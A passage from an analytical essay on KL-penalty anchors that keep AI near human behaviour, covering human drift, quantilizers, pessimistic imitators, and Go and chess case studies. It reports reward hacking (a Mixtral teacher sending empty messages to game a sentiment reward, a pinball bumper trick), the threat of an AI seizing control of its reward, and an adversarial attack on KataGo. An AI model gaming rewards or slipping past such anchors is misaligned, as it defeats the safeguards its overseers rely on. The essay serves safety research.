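KL(AI from new) ≤ (1 − *s*) × KL(AI from old)

If *s* is again 10%, an AI that started 1 nat away from people might end up 0.9 nats away, whereas one that started 20 nats away ends up at most 2.3 nats away. Drift therefore reduces the distance most for the behaviour that was least like people's, which is the behaviour a safety anchor is supposed to prevent.

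Both limits follow from the definition of KL divergence, but real drift fits the mixture only roughly. People copy an AI in some situations and not in others, so *s* has to vary too. In professional Go, it would be high for corner sequences and close to zero for the first two moves. *s* also describes people's combined behaviour, not each person's. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants' answers shifted towards the biased network's by an amount that corresponds to an *s* of about 76%, but everyone could have shifted a little without anyone copying three-quarters of the network's answers.

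Some drift does not fit the mixture. Podcast speakers who began to avoid "delve" moved away from the AI, and so do chess players who choose a rare move to escape an opponent's preparation. Neither limit applies in these cases, and the divergence can grow.

### Whole sequences and single actions

Most systems take many actions in a row, and the strength of the limit depends on how people spread their copying across those actions. Suppose an AI takes 100 actions that nobody used to take, and *s* is 10%.

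If one person in ten copies the AI from beginning to end, the mixture formula applies to the whole sequence, so KL(AI from human) is at most 2.3 nats for all 100 actions together. If instead everyone copies the AI on a random tenth of their actions, hardly anyone produces the full sequence. The 2.3-nat limit then applies to each action separately, and the total can reach 230 nats.

The total is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, and the two cases differ in when the divergence occurs. When one person in ten copies the AI throughout, almost all of the 2.3 nats come from the first action. Anyone who takes that action is almost certainly a copier, so a good anchor will predict that the next 99 actions follow the AI too, and the AI can take them while adding almost nothing to the total.

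To predict this, the anchor has to take earlier actions into account. A language model does so because it predicts each word from all the text before it. The anchor that Cornelisse and colleagues built for their simulated drivers receives only the car's state, nearby road users and nearby stretches of road, so it could recognise a copier only if the current traffic situation revealed one.

Go professionals are closer to the first case, because they learn each corner sequence as a whole. The eight moves of the leading new pattern have a combined surprise of only 1.68 nats. It would be 13.4 nats if players had picked up each move separately, with an 18.7% chance each time. The spread of single words such as "delve" is probably closer to the second case.

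### How 5% of people can change what the AI does

In the earlier junction example, people push in once in 10,000 times, so pushing in has a surprise of 9.2 nats. Suppose that pushing in earns the AI 5 more units of reward than waiting and that β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1. All these numbers are invented for illustration. Under the formula for the best policy, the AI multiplies the human odds of pushing in by exp(5), or about 148, so it pushes in 1.5% of the time.

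Suppose that 5% of drivers start pushing in every time. The probability that a human driver pushes in becomes 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05, or about 5.01%, and the surprise falls to 3.0 nats. If engineers fit a new anchor to the whole population and change nothing else, the AI now pushes in 89% of the time.

| Drivers who have adopted the habit | Surprise of pushing in (nats) | The anchored AI pushes in |
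|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 6.8 | 14% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 60% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 89% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 94% |

The AI has the same goal and penalty in every row, but it pushes in 50% of the time once about 0.7% of drivers have adopted the habit. That change in drivers' behaviour would be easy to miss in a small sample of driving.

The designer cannot fully undo this by raising β. A heavier penalty moves the AI towards the human policy, and people now push in 5% of the time. As long as pushing in earns more reward than waiting, the AI will do it at least that often, so no value of β brings the rate back to 1.5%.

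The anchored AI seldom pushed in to begin with, so the drivers probably did not learn the habit from it. They could have learned it from a different system with no anchor, just as Go professionals learned from engines not built to resemble people. One company's product can therefore weaken another company's anchor.

The arithmetic is the same whether the new habit is good or bad. In Brinkmann and colleagues' puzzle, an anchor built from people who missed the best route would have held an AI back from it, while one built after people had learned the route would have let the AI use it. Drift corrects a mistake in the anchor in that case, but at the junction it may remove the only thing that kept the AI from a dangerous manoeuvre.

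### The opposite penalty had little to lose

KL(human from AI) was weak from the start, so it falls much less than KL(AI from human) when people drift. If an AI behaves like people half the time and otherwise takes an action that no person takes, KL(human from AI) is 0.69 nats and KL(AI from human) is infinite. If human behaviour then shifts 5% of the way towards the AI's, KL(human from AI) falls to 0.58 nats and KL(AI from human) falls to 1.16 nats.

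The junction example gives the same result. With the same reward and β, an AI penalised by KL(human from AI) pushes in 80% of the time before any driver has copied it and 81% of the time after 5% of drivers have. The simulated drivers of Cornelisse and colleagues have this kind of penalty, so drift in human driving would do little to loosen the constraint on them.

Total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities, is no better for this purpose. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a designer limits this distance, the only actions that become more likely than under the anchor are reward-maximising ones, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Of the three measures, only KL(AI from human) rules out actions that people never take, so it can lose the most protection when a few people start taking them.

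### Quantilizers

Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward can make the AI take almost any action that people sometimes take. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer to prevent this by capping how much more often than people an AI can take each action. As MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designer ranks the possible actions by how well the AI expects them to score, then keeps the highest-ranked actions until their total probability under the human distribution reaches *q*. The AI picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often people take it. With *q* at 1%, it acts like a person whose choice happens to be among the best-scoring 1%.

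Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, spells out why this limits harm. An action above the cut-off has its human probability divided by *q*, an action below it has a probability of zero, and the action at the cut-off gets whatever remains. For every action, then,

quantilizer(*a*) ≤ human(*a*) / *q*

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does, and adding up over all actions, gives

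expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the human distribution

The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, but the result requires that no action has unmeasured benefits that could offset the harm from others. Otherwise the human average might look harmless because good and bad effects cancel out, even though the best-scoring 1% had only bad effects.

The bound also depends on how much harm people do. Suppose *q* is 1% and people take some harmful action one time in a million. The quantilizer then takes it at most 0.01% of the time. If the human frequency rises to one in a thousand, the bound rises to 10%. It still holds, but it no longer offers much protection.

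The quantilizer reaches its bound only when the harmful action is in the top 1% by expected score. It never takes an action that scores poorly, however many people adopt it. But people are most likely to copy an AI's action if it appears to work well, so the actions that spread will often be ones a similar AI would rate highly. Once the top-scoring action makes up 1% of human behaviour, the quantilizer takes it every time, as an unrestricted AI would.

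The bound is much weaker when a quantilizer makes a series of separate choices. Over three choices, the factor of 100 applies three times, so a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely as it is among people. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids the compounding by treating a whole strategy for a task as one action, so the factor applies only once. Drift can still undermine this version if people copy whole strategies.

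One of Carey's three experiments shows how little copying this might take. In the computer game Video Pinball, a learning program can trap the ball between two bumpers, where it keeps bouncing and scoring. Carey treated this as a trick the designer did not want, and fitted quantilizers to 380 recorded human games. The top 1% of those games is about four, so if four of the players had learned the trick from a machine and got the highest scores with it, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% would have imitated little besides the trick.

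The quantilizers did better than pure reward-seeking programs in all three of Carey's tasks. According to the detailed results, they clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a simulated hopping robot, with *q* at 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including Video Pinball, the only task of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The abstract reports more broadly that they outperformed the baselines.

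### Failure without any drift

A KL penalty could fail even if human behaviour never changed, because the imitator only approximates people. This is the main argument of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen and colleagues, conference version 2025).

Part of the problem is that engineers fit the imitator by minimising KL(human from imitator), which barely penalises it for giving a small probability to an action that people never take. If that probability is 1%, the error adds only 0.01 nats. An AI that copied the imitator exactly would take the action 1% of the time and incur no penalty, even though its true KL(AI from human) would be infinite.

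A more serious difficulty arises in situations the imitator has never seen. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those that can be written as shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the records has a rival that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. The records contain no evidence against the rival, because the event has never happened.

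The rival needs a slightly longer program, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. With Δ extra bits, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's prediction follows the reward-seeking policy after the event. The argument behind the −ln(*s*) limit then applies with 2^(−Δ) in place of *s*, so switching to that policy uses at most 0.69 × Δ nats. At 30 extra bits, the limit is about 21 nats in total over the rest of the AI's existence. The inequality is the same as for drift, but here no person has adopted the behaviour. The imitator gives it some probability because the records do not rule it out.

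Collecting more records barely helps. As the simplest unprecedented events occur, the AI has to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The result is dangerous only if getting close to the maximum reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward. They think this danger is plausible for a sufficiently capable system.

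### The teacher who learned to say nothing

No real imitator considers every computable hypothesis, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an AI to write the teacher's lines in a conversation while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the teacher's reward. The original Mixtral was also the anchor, and the teacher could depart from it by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others over a whole 256-token conversation.

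The teachers learned to send empty messages. The student often replied with one too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came when the teacher first began sending empty messages. After a few, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation.

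GPT-3.5, judging pairs of conversations, preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. In longer conversations, the same budget allowed less divergence per token, yet empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter ones in the 10-nat runs and more frequent in the 20-nat runs. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

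Cohen and colleagues blame the imitator. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that as many as 1 in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence. Their argument is reasonable but hard to check, because Mixtral probably learned from a great deal of web text, including broken transcripts with missing lines. Some of the probability it gives to silence could therefore be an accurate prediction of its data. The experiment also used few runs, and they discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The experiment supports the claim that an AI can steer an imitator into a simple pattern within a small budget, but not the claim that the best way to earn reward will generally be simple enough for this to work.

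An error in the reward can also defeat the penalty, even when both the people and the imitator are faultless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this happens when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to stop the AI from exploiting them. Suppose the anchor gives some answer a probability of one in a billion, and the reward overrates that answer by 10,000 units. An AI that gives this answer 1% of the time gains about 100 units of reward on average while diverging from the anchor by only 0.15 nats, and its answers are no more useful than before. The errors of the reward models tested in the paper appeared light-tailed, so this is more a concern for future rewards than for those models.

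### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator to handle uncertainty about how people behave. It keeps a set of hypotheses about human behaviour that are plausible given the records, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose that under one hypothesis people push in 1% of the time and otherwise wait, and under the other they always wait. The pessimistic imitator gives pushing in a probability of zero and waiting a probability of 99%. The remaining 1% is the probability that it asks a person what to do.

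If the true human policy is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. So KL(AI from imitator) is at least KL(AI from human), and an AI that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of people. Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The designer can make the set of hypotheses as likely as they wish to include the true policy by keeping less plausible ones in it. A larger set leads to more requests for help, though these become rarer with time.

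Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same hypothesis. They also accept that staying close to people limits how far an AI can surpass them.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong made that last point more bluntly, in reply to a post about Cohen and colleagues' paper. The plan seems to work, they wrote, until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another commenter answered that anyone able to judge which outcomes deserve reward in a new situation can probably also judge what normal behaviour would be there. The first commenter doubted this, because it is easy to reward a cure for malaria without recognising the steps towards it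 as things a person might do. The doubt seems justified for research, which often aims to do something nobody has done, but less so for a task such as driving, where ordinary competent behaviour is good enough.

A commenter also suggested applying the penalty at several scales, such as to a summary of a conversation as well as to its individual tokens. A teacher who says nothing might look far stranger in a summary than token by token. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether a model's probabilities reflect this.

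*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) develops the earlier idea of asking for help. It proves that an agent can learn to earn high rewards where some mistakes are permanent, while consulting a mentor on a shrinking share of its decisions. The agent does this by applying what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the imitator. Its agent maximises reward most of the time, but the agent's model of the world allows for a very large loss, −*L*, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. A long run of good rewards teaches the agent to expect more of them in familiar circumstances. Something unprecedented makes the large loss seem possible again, so the agent's predicted reward drops and a trusted mentor takes over. If *L* is large enough, the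 agent will never be the first to bring about any given event that a short program can recognise.

This agent cannot be computed exactly either, and it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. Drift could weaken both designs. The pessimistic imitator keeps an AI close to the people who supplied its records, so if 5% of them have learned from another AI to push in, pushing in is part of the behaviour it preserves. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee depends on what the mentors have already done, not on how common that behaviour is among people. When *L* is only just large enough, the guarantee lapses after one mentor has caused the event once, and a larger *L* only raises the number of precedents required.

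## Is agreement with people still independent evidence about an AI?

Copying loosens an anchor whether the copied action is good or bad. It makes human agreement weaker evidence about an AI only if people who have learned from the AI are less selective about its actions than people who have not. The argument that agreement has lost its value runs as follows:

1. When people agree with an AI's action, this is evidence that the action is sound, because people judge separately from the AI.
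2. People exposed to an AI move towards its behaviour.
3. They do so without checking each change by their own judgement.
4. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the AI's actions are sound.

A sound action here is one a fully informed person would approve of. In Go, that is roughly a move that does not reduce the player's chance of winning.

### The cost of copying, in odds

Suppose that people who have never seen the AI at work agree with 60% of its sound actions and 6% of its unsound ones. If one of these people agrees with an action, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is sound by 60/6 = 10, the likelihood ratio. If 80% of the AI's actions are sound, the odds rise from 4:1 to 40:1, so about 2.4% of the actions that the person agrees with are unsound.

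Now suppose that 30% of people copy everything the AI does. A person picked at random will agree with

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 72% of sound actions

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 34.2% of unsound actions

The person now agrees more often, but their agreement is much less useful as evidence. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.1, and 10.6% of the actions the person agrees with are unsound.

The result is different if those 30% are selective about which actions they adopt. In the table, they adopt every sound action but reject some of the unsound ones.

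| What the exposed 30% do with unsound actions | Agreement with sound actions | Agreement with unsound actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy them all | 72% | 34.2% | 2.1 |
| Reject half | 72% | 19.2% | 3.8 |
| Reject nine in ten | 72% | 7.2% | 10 |
| Reject 99 in 100 | 72% | 4.5% | 16 |

The ratio for the whole population lies between the ratio for exposed people and the ratio for everyone else. If exposed people accept all sound actions and one in ten unsound ones, their ratio is 10. This is the same as the ratio for people who have never seen the AI, so it makes no difference how many people are exposed. If exposed people still accept all sound actions but reject 99 in 100 unsound ones, agreement is better evidence than it was before the AI arrived. The argument therefore depends on whether people check what they adopt.

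When people copy an AI on trust, their agreement weakens most as evidence where it used to be strongest. Suppose people accept a certain kind of disastrous action one time in a million and agree with 60% of sound actions. They are then 600,000 times as likely to agree with a sound action as with a disastrous one. If 1% of people start copying everything the AI does, this likelihood ratio drops to about 60.

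Asking a second person also helps less. In the original example, agreement from two unexposed people raises the odds by a factor of 100. When 30% of people copy everything, agreement from two people raises the odds by a factor of only 4.4.

### People were never fully independent

Go players followed trusted authorities such as Go Seigen long before they had engines. People can also make the same mistake without any contact, as nearly everyone did in the human-only groups that attempted Brinkmann and colleagues' puzzle. Counting each of their choices as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence against the route they missed.

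When people check an AI, their independence from the AI matters more than their independence from each other. People who copy each other may make the same mistakes, but those are not necessarily the AI's mistakes. If fashions among Go players are unrelated to a particular engine's quirks, a fashion will lead players to back one of the engine's bad moves only by coincidence, so their agreement with the engine keeps much of its value as evidence. Once players copy the engine, they make the same errors it does, and their agreement is weaker evidence that a move is good.

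For agreement to be independent evidence, the AI must also not have copied people. The openings that self-taught Go engines share with players from before AlphaGo meet both conditions, because neither group learned from the other. A language model's agreement with people is harder to interpret, because the model learned from what people wrote and would reproduce many of their mistakes.

Exposure to AI also affects some decisions far more than others, so a single likelihood ratio for "agreement with professionals" would be misleading. In Go, an AI's agreement with professionals about where to start is still about as informative as it was in 2015, but agreement about an early 3-3 invasion is much less informative than it was then.

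AI's influence may also have faded in some parts of the game. In an interview with Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said that top players mostly no longer apply what they learn from AI in their games against people. This seems inconsistent with the concentration of corner patterns through 2021, unless he meant more recent games or the later parts of a game. He also argued that the main lesson players took from engines about the opening was that they can break off almost any standard sequence early if the position elsewhere on the board justifies it. Players who have absorbed this general principle may choose moves that no engine has shown them.

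### When players can check what they adopt

People can check some engine moves for themselves. In *The Game Is Not over Yet* (2020), Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that an engine's output is most useful when a person could have thought of the idea but had overlooked a key move later in the sequence. Once the engine shows that move, a strong player can work through the position and see why the idea succeeds. Although the player learned the idea from the engine, they can now defend it without one, so their agreement is some evidence that the idea is sound.

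Morse described a way of studying that encourages such checks. He forms a theory about a position, predicts how a certain move will change KataGo's score, and then looks. If he expected to gain half a point and KataGo shows a loss of three, he tries to work out why and revises the theory. He contrasted this with players who look at the answer first and so never form a question.

Top professionals sometimes overrule the engine. According to Morse, Shin Jin-seo has used commentaries on his own championship games to point out KataGo recommendations he believes are errors and to name the moves he considers correct. This is the most direct evidence that a player who trains heavily with an engine can still reject its advice. The evidence would be stronger if somebody collected these objections and tested each position with a much longer search, or by playing it out many times with several engines.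 If Shin proved right in most of them, his agreement with KataGo elsewhere would deserve considerable weight.

Competition also discourages players from adopting bad moves, but only if their opponents can punish those moves. A move that loses half a point against perfect play may never make anyone lose a game. If every opponent has learned from the same engine, they may all overlook the same reply.

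### Why players copy on trust

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think that ideas a player can check are less common. More often, they write, an engine chooses a move because it judges the whole board better than a person does, and that judgement is hard to explain in human terms. The player's own move may be perfectly good and the engine's only slightly better. The player can then either ignore the advice or take it on trust.

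Players can take an engine's judgement on trust by memorising long sequences it has rated as fair. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that such a player can have no idea what to do next once the opponent departs from the sequence. This is a more specific form of the objection that players improved only in the first 60 moves. It also suggests that seeing whether a player can punish an unfamiliar bad reply would probably show whether they understand the sequence or have only memorised it.

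Mok Jin-seok, head coach of South Korea's national Go team, says players must "make it their own" when they learn from AI, as quoted in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*. A player could do that by understanding a move or by practising it until it feels familiar, and may find it hard to tell which has happened. When players review a game with an engine open, they see its choice before they have judged the position themselves, and that choice can then look like the natural move. Similarly, someone reviewing a suspected cheat's game may see the engine's move and decide that any strong player would have found it. This observation from the Go world is anecdotal, but an experiment could easily measure the effect by asking half the reviewers to write down their own move before seeing the engine's.

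Morse's method of study has a related weakness. He forms his own theories but keeps or rejects them based on KataGo's evaluations. If KataGo misjudges a kind of position, careful study will lead him to understand and adopt the misjudgement. To filter out an engine's errors, a player needs another source of feedback, such as games against people or a calculation the player can follow to the end.

People also have a rational reason to defer, and it gets stronger as AI improves. The people described earlier agree with 60% of sound actions and 6% of unsound ones. If 80% of the AI's actions are sound, their objections are right 37% of the time. If 99% are sound, the same judgement makes their objections right only 2.3% of the time. A sensible player who keeps checking who was right will learn to stop objecting. That player will make better moves, but their agreement will no longer help anyone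 find the 1% of actions that are unsound.

Players already seem to behave this way when they face an engine. Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reports that when an engine starts a fight or leaves one of its own groups undefended, the human opponent is nearly certain that it has a good follow-up. This belief affects the opponent's strategy before anyone has checked whether the follow-up exists. Morse noticed that weaker players have similarly become far too confident that a move is right once KataGo agrees with it.

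The best measurement of filtering comes from outside games. In one of Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments, people got 7% of the critical images wrong without the AI and 33% after it had gone. They made almost no errors on the other images, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement fell from roughly 14 to 3. Go professionals have expertise and feedback, which those participants lacked, so they probably filter better, but no comparable figure exists for them. A researcher could get one by showing professionals a set of engine recommendations, replacing a few with plausible moves that lose several points, and counting how many of each kind the players use in later games. Volunteers who knew that some advice would be false would be more suspicious than usual, so the result would be a lower limit on how much they copy.

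### Catching people who play like engines

When chess and Go organisers suspect a player of secretly using an engine, they have to decide whether the player's moves look human. The tests they use every day measure human-likeness, and have the same problem as a test for AI systems, because honest players study with the engines that cheats consult.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known statistical method in chess. An engine first evaluates the possible moves in each position. Using past games by players at each rating, Regan estimates how likely a player of that rating is to choose a move, given how much worse it is than the engine's best. One parameter describes how sensitive the player is to small differences in value, and another how consistently the player avoids large errors. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choice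 over all the positions gives an expected number of matches. The test score is then

*z* = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

Comparing a player's engine matches with the expected total is much fairer than using the raw match rate. An obvious recapture adds nearly one to the expected total, while a quiet position with five equally good moves adds far less, so someone who plays a game full of forced moves will match the engine often without looking suspicious.

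Suppose we expect a player to match the engine in half of 200 positions. The mean is 100 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 121 matches give a *z* of 3. An honest player would score that high about once in 740 attempts. If organisers screened 10,000 honest players, they would still expect to flag about 13, so a high score is a reason to investigate but not enough to convict.

The expected total depends on the player's rating, which only measures results against other players. If everyone learns equally from engines, ratings stay the same while match rates rise, so a test fitted to older games will predict too few matches. An uncorrected rise of two percentage points, about what Bilalić and colleagues found among top chess players, would raise an honest player's average *z* by 0.6 over 200 positions. Over 625 positions, the average would rise by 1, and the share of honest players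 scoring above 3 would go from 13 in 10,000 to about 228 in 10,000. Collecting more moves normally makes a test more reliable, but when the rise is uncorrected, it produces more false alarms.

Skipping the first moves of each game removes some false alarms, since players often know those moves by heart. Refitting the expected rates to recent games would remove the rest, but it would make cheats harder to catch. If honest players now match the engine 52% of the time instead of 50%, a cheat who matches it 60% of the time stands out by 8 points instead of 10, and organisers need about 56% more positions to reach the same *z*. If the recent games include undetected cheats, the refitted rates will also be higher than honest players' true rates.

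Drift in human behaviour helps an AI system, although it hurts honest chess players. As people take up an AI's habits, the AI looks more human on any test fitted to recent human behaviour, even if the AI hasn't changed.

In Go, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a different sign of cheating, which is how consistently a player performs from move to move. Even excellent players sometimes play badly for a stretch, which engines seldom do. Consistency may remain more reliable evidence than the match rate, because studying with an engine can improve a player's average move without preventing lapses of attention.

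Neither measure works well against someone who consults an engine only when stuck. At the average match rate, a Go professional matches the engine about 31 times in a game, give or take 5. Looking up three difficult moves adds at most three matches, well within the normal variation, although those three moves could decide the game. Human-likeness scores for AI systems have the same limitation, because an average over thousands of ordinary actions can hide a few that no person would take.

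A dispute in online Go shows that a similarity score may not be enough to establish whether someone used an AI. In early 2018 a referee in the European Team Championship accused a player of using an engine, voided the player's results and banned them from the rest of the event. The accusers argued that the player's moves were too close to those preferred by the engine Leela, and much closer than in the player's games at a physical board. Other players objected that this evidence was circumstantial and that the accusers had not explained their analysis properly. The player's team appealed, and the ban was lifted.

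By then, a version of Leela about as strong as the top European players was widely available, so an honest player could have matched it more often by studying with it. Comparing the player's online games with their over-the-board games was a reasonable way to allow for this, since study should affect both. But the two kinds of game can differ in time limits, strength of opponents and how many moves are nearly forced. A convincing comparison would have needed an expected match rate for each position, as in Regan's method, and a threshold chosen before anyone looked at the games. The successful appeal does not show whether the similarity had an innocent cause.

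Filming the player avoids most of these difficulties because it checks for engine use directly and requires no assumption about how often people play engine moves.

### The ring that engines misjudged

Go engines had a serious weakness that people could easily recognise. Tony Wang and other researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, and its play exposed errors in how KataGo evaluated nested groups. The program would get KataGo to build a chain of stones in a closed ring around a small enemy group, then gradually surround the ring from outside. A chain is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until it was too late to save, although a person could count the remaining empty points and see the danger.

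People recognised this mistake only after an adversarial program exposed it, even though professionals and amateurs were already studying with KataGo every day. Rings of this kind rarely come up unless someone aims for them, so ordinary games gave players little chance to disagree with KataGo. People could understand the error once they saw it, and one player then learned the trick and beat an engine with it, without a computer's help.

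Comparing engines with one another would not have been enough either, because the ring trick also worked against other strong engines, which had learned in similar ways. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen had suggested in 2020 that such misjudgements are specific to particular networks, in which case a second engine should catch them.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions it got wrong. Morse told Lantz that the obvious versions of the trick no longer work. But researchers kept finding new attacks after such fixes, and Morse expects that many other patterns still mislead KataGo. The ring became famous because people could easily understand it, but he sees no reason why the other patterns should be easy to understand.

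Training an AI on people's disagreements can make their agreement less useful as a check, even if people never copy the AI. Suppose that an AI takes 1,000 sound actions and 100 unsound ones, and that people agree with 600 of the sound actions and 6 of the unsound ones. Developers investigate every disagreement and train the AI to stop taking the 94 unsound actions that people rejected. The AI is now much safer, but people agree with all six of its remaining errors and object only to sound actions. Asking the same people about the same actions again cannot reveal those errors, so the developers need new situations or new kinds of check.

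Players who trained with the faulty KataGo probably did not learn to misjudge rings as it did. They had learned as beginners to count the empty points around a chain, and they seldom saw the engine make this mistake. But they might still make it themselves while looking at the engine's evaluation, because a 99% win rate gives a strong player good reason to assume that the ring is safe without counting. One could test both possibilities by giving ring positions to players who study with engines and players who don't, first without an evaluation and then with the faulty KataGo's. If the two groups did equally well without the evaluation and equally badly with it, then training with engines would not have damaged players' knowledge, but seeing the evaluation would have made them less willing to use it.

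### How Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with two extra stones

Shin Jin-seo, the most engine-like player in the world, won his July 2026 match against KataGo with a handicap worth about 18 points. Yangcheng Evening News reports that he also had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo also played without its mode for handicap games, according to Morse. In that mode it favours aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly.

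KataGo opened the first game with a very unusual move. Morse recounts that Shin took it as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of looking for the best moves, so he defended too much. He then tried to make up for this by starting a fight in the centre, and lost. Shin seems to have been wrong about what KataGo was doing.

In the second game, Shin chose the flying knife, one of the longest standard corner sequences. It filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo's evaluations don't account for what an opponent has memorised, and Morse suggests that it therefore treated the sequence as a difficult fight in which a person would go wrong. Shin already knew the answers from studying with KataGo. He found the later fighting much harder and said afterwards that at one stage he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points.

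Shin avoided complicated fights in the third game, which helped him win by 11.5 points. Morse says Shin deliberately gave up small amounts of his lead for simpler positions. He lost only about 7 points of his 18-point lead, compared with about 14 in the second game. Shin told Busan Ilbo (2026) that he felt sure of winning before move 100 because he did not expect the territories to change much.

Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* (2026) concludes that Shin won by abandoning the engine-like style that had made him the world's best player. That explanation fits the third game better than the second, in which he relied on a sequence he had learned from KataGo itself. The article quotes Shin as saying that simply copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that building the game in his own style mattered more. Busan Ilbo reports that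 he sees AI as something to understand, not imitate.

KataGo outscored Shin in all three games once the handicap is taken into account, and he told Busan Ilbo that an even game is still too hard for people, so his results do not show that he can find errors in its play at will. But his experience does show why the best move for an engine can be the wrong move for a person. KataGo evaluates a fight as if both sides will continue with moves of KataGo's quality. A person who copies the first move and then has to continue alone may be better off with a simpler move that the engine rates two points lower.

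Morse thinks that Shin calculated at least as well as KataGo during the match, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of several good positions was better. This is one teacher's impression, and it contradicts the usual view of what computers are good at. If he is right, a player like Shin could give fairly independent evidence about whether a group of stones will live, because he can work through the moves himself. His agreement with KataGo about which side of the board to play on would be much weaker evidence, because he has few ways to check that judgement and has spent years learning it from KataGo.

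## What happens if the reference is kept up to date?

Updating the reference keeps it in line with how people behave now, which is useful when they have changed for good reasons. But if they are copying the AI, each update also lets the AI do more of what they have copied. After a few updates, the AI may nearly always take an action that the original reference almost ruled out.

The case for updating the reference is still strong. Traffic laws change, doctors learn better treatments, and societies come to reject practices they once accepted. An old reference would penalise an AI for keeping up with these changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot trained on its user's current preferences. If the user currently approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even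 if he would later have come to question them.

### Four rounds at the junction

This example uses the same junction and invented numbers as before: a human rate of 1 in 10,000, a reward advantage of 5 and a β of 1. In each round, engineers train the AI against an anchor fitted to drivers' current behaviour. Drivers then copy 10% of their behaviour from the AI, as in the mixture model, and the engineers refit the anchor to the new behaviour.

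| Round | People push in | The AI pushes in | KL(AI from human), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.16% | 19% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 75% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 9.3% | 94% | 2.0 |

After the fourth round of copying, 18% of human drivers push in. If the original anchor had been kept, the AI would have stayed at 1.5%, and drivers who copied only this AI could never have pushed in more often than that.

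The AI does not aim to change anyone at any step. Each version does what earns the most reward after the penalty. While the habit is rare, the AI pushes in about 148 times as often as people do, so copying a tenth of its behaviour multiplies the human rate by roughly 15.7 (0.9 + 14.8). By the fourth round, the AI pushes in as often as it would have under the original anchor with β at 0.42, although nobody has changed β. Raising β to 5 lowers the multiplier from 15.7 to 1.17, which slows the growth but does not stop it.

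The last column, the distance between the AI and people, would mislead anyone who used it to measure how human-like the AI is. The distance peaks in the third round and then shrinks because people are catching up with the AI. If the rounds continue, everyone ends up pushing in, and the AI looks perfectly human by this measure.

Copying 10% per round is a lot, though how much depends on how long a round lasts. Professional Go players took up their leading new corner pattern more widely than that soon after Leela's release. It is less realistic to assume that people copy the AI's actions in proportion to how often it takes them. People are more likely to adopt a strategy if it is visibly better and they can learn it, so real copying could be much faster or slower than in the table.

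People may also reject the action:

- If they copy other things but never this, the AI stays at 1.5%.
- If they reject it nine times in ten, so that they copy only 1% per round, the AI first pushes in more than half the time in the seventh round instead of the third.
- If half of those who push in give it up each round, the habit still spreads unless copying is below about 0.34% per round.
- If the sight of the AI pushing in makes people do it a tenth as often as before, the next anchor holds the AI to 0.15%.

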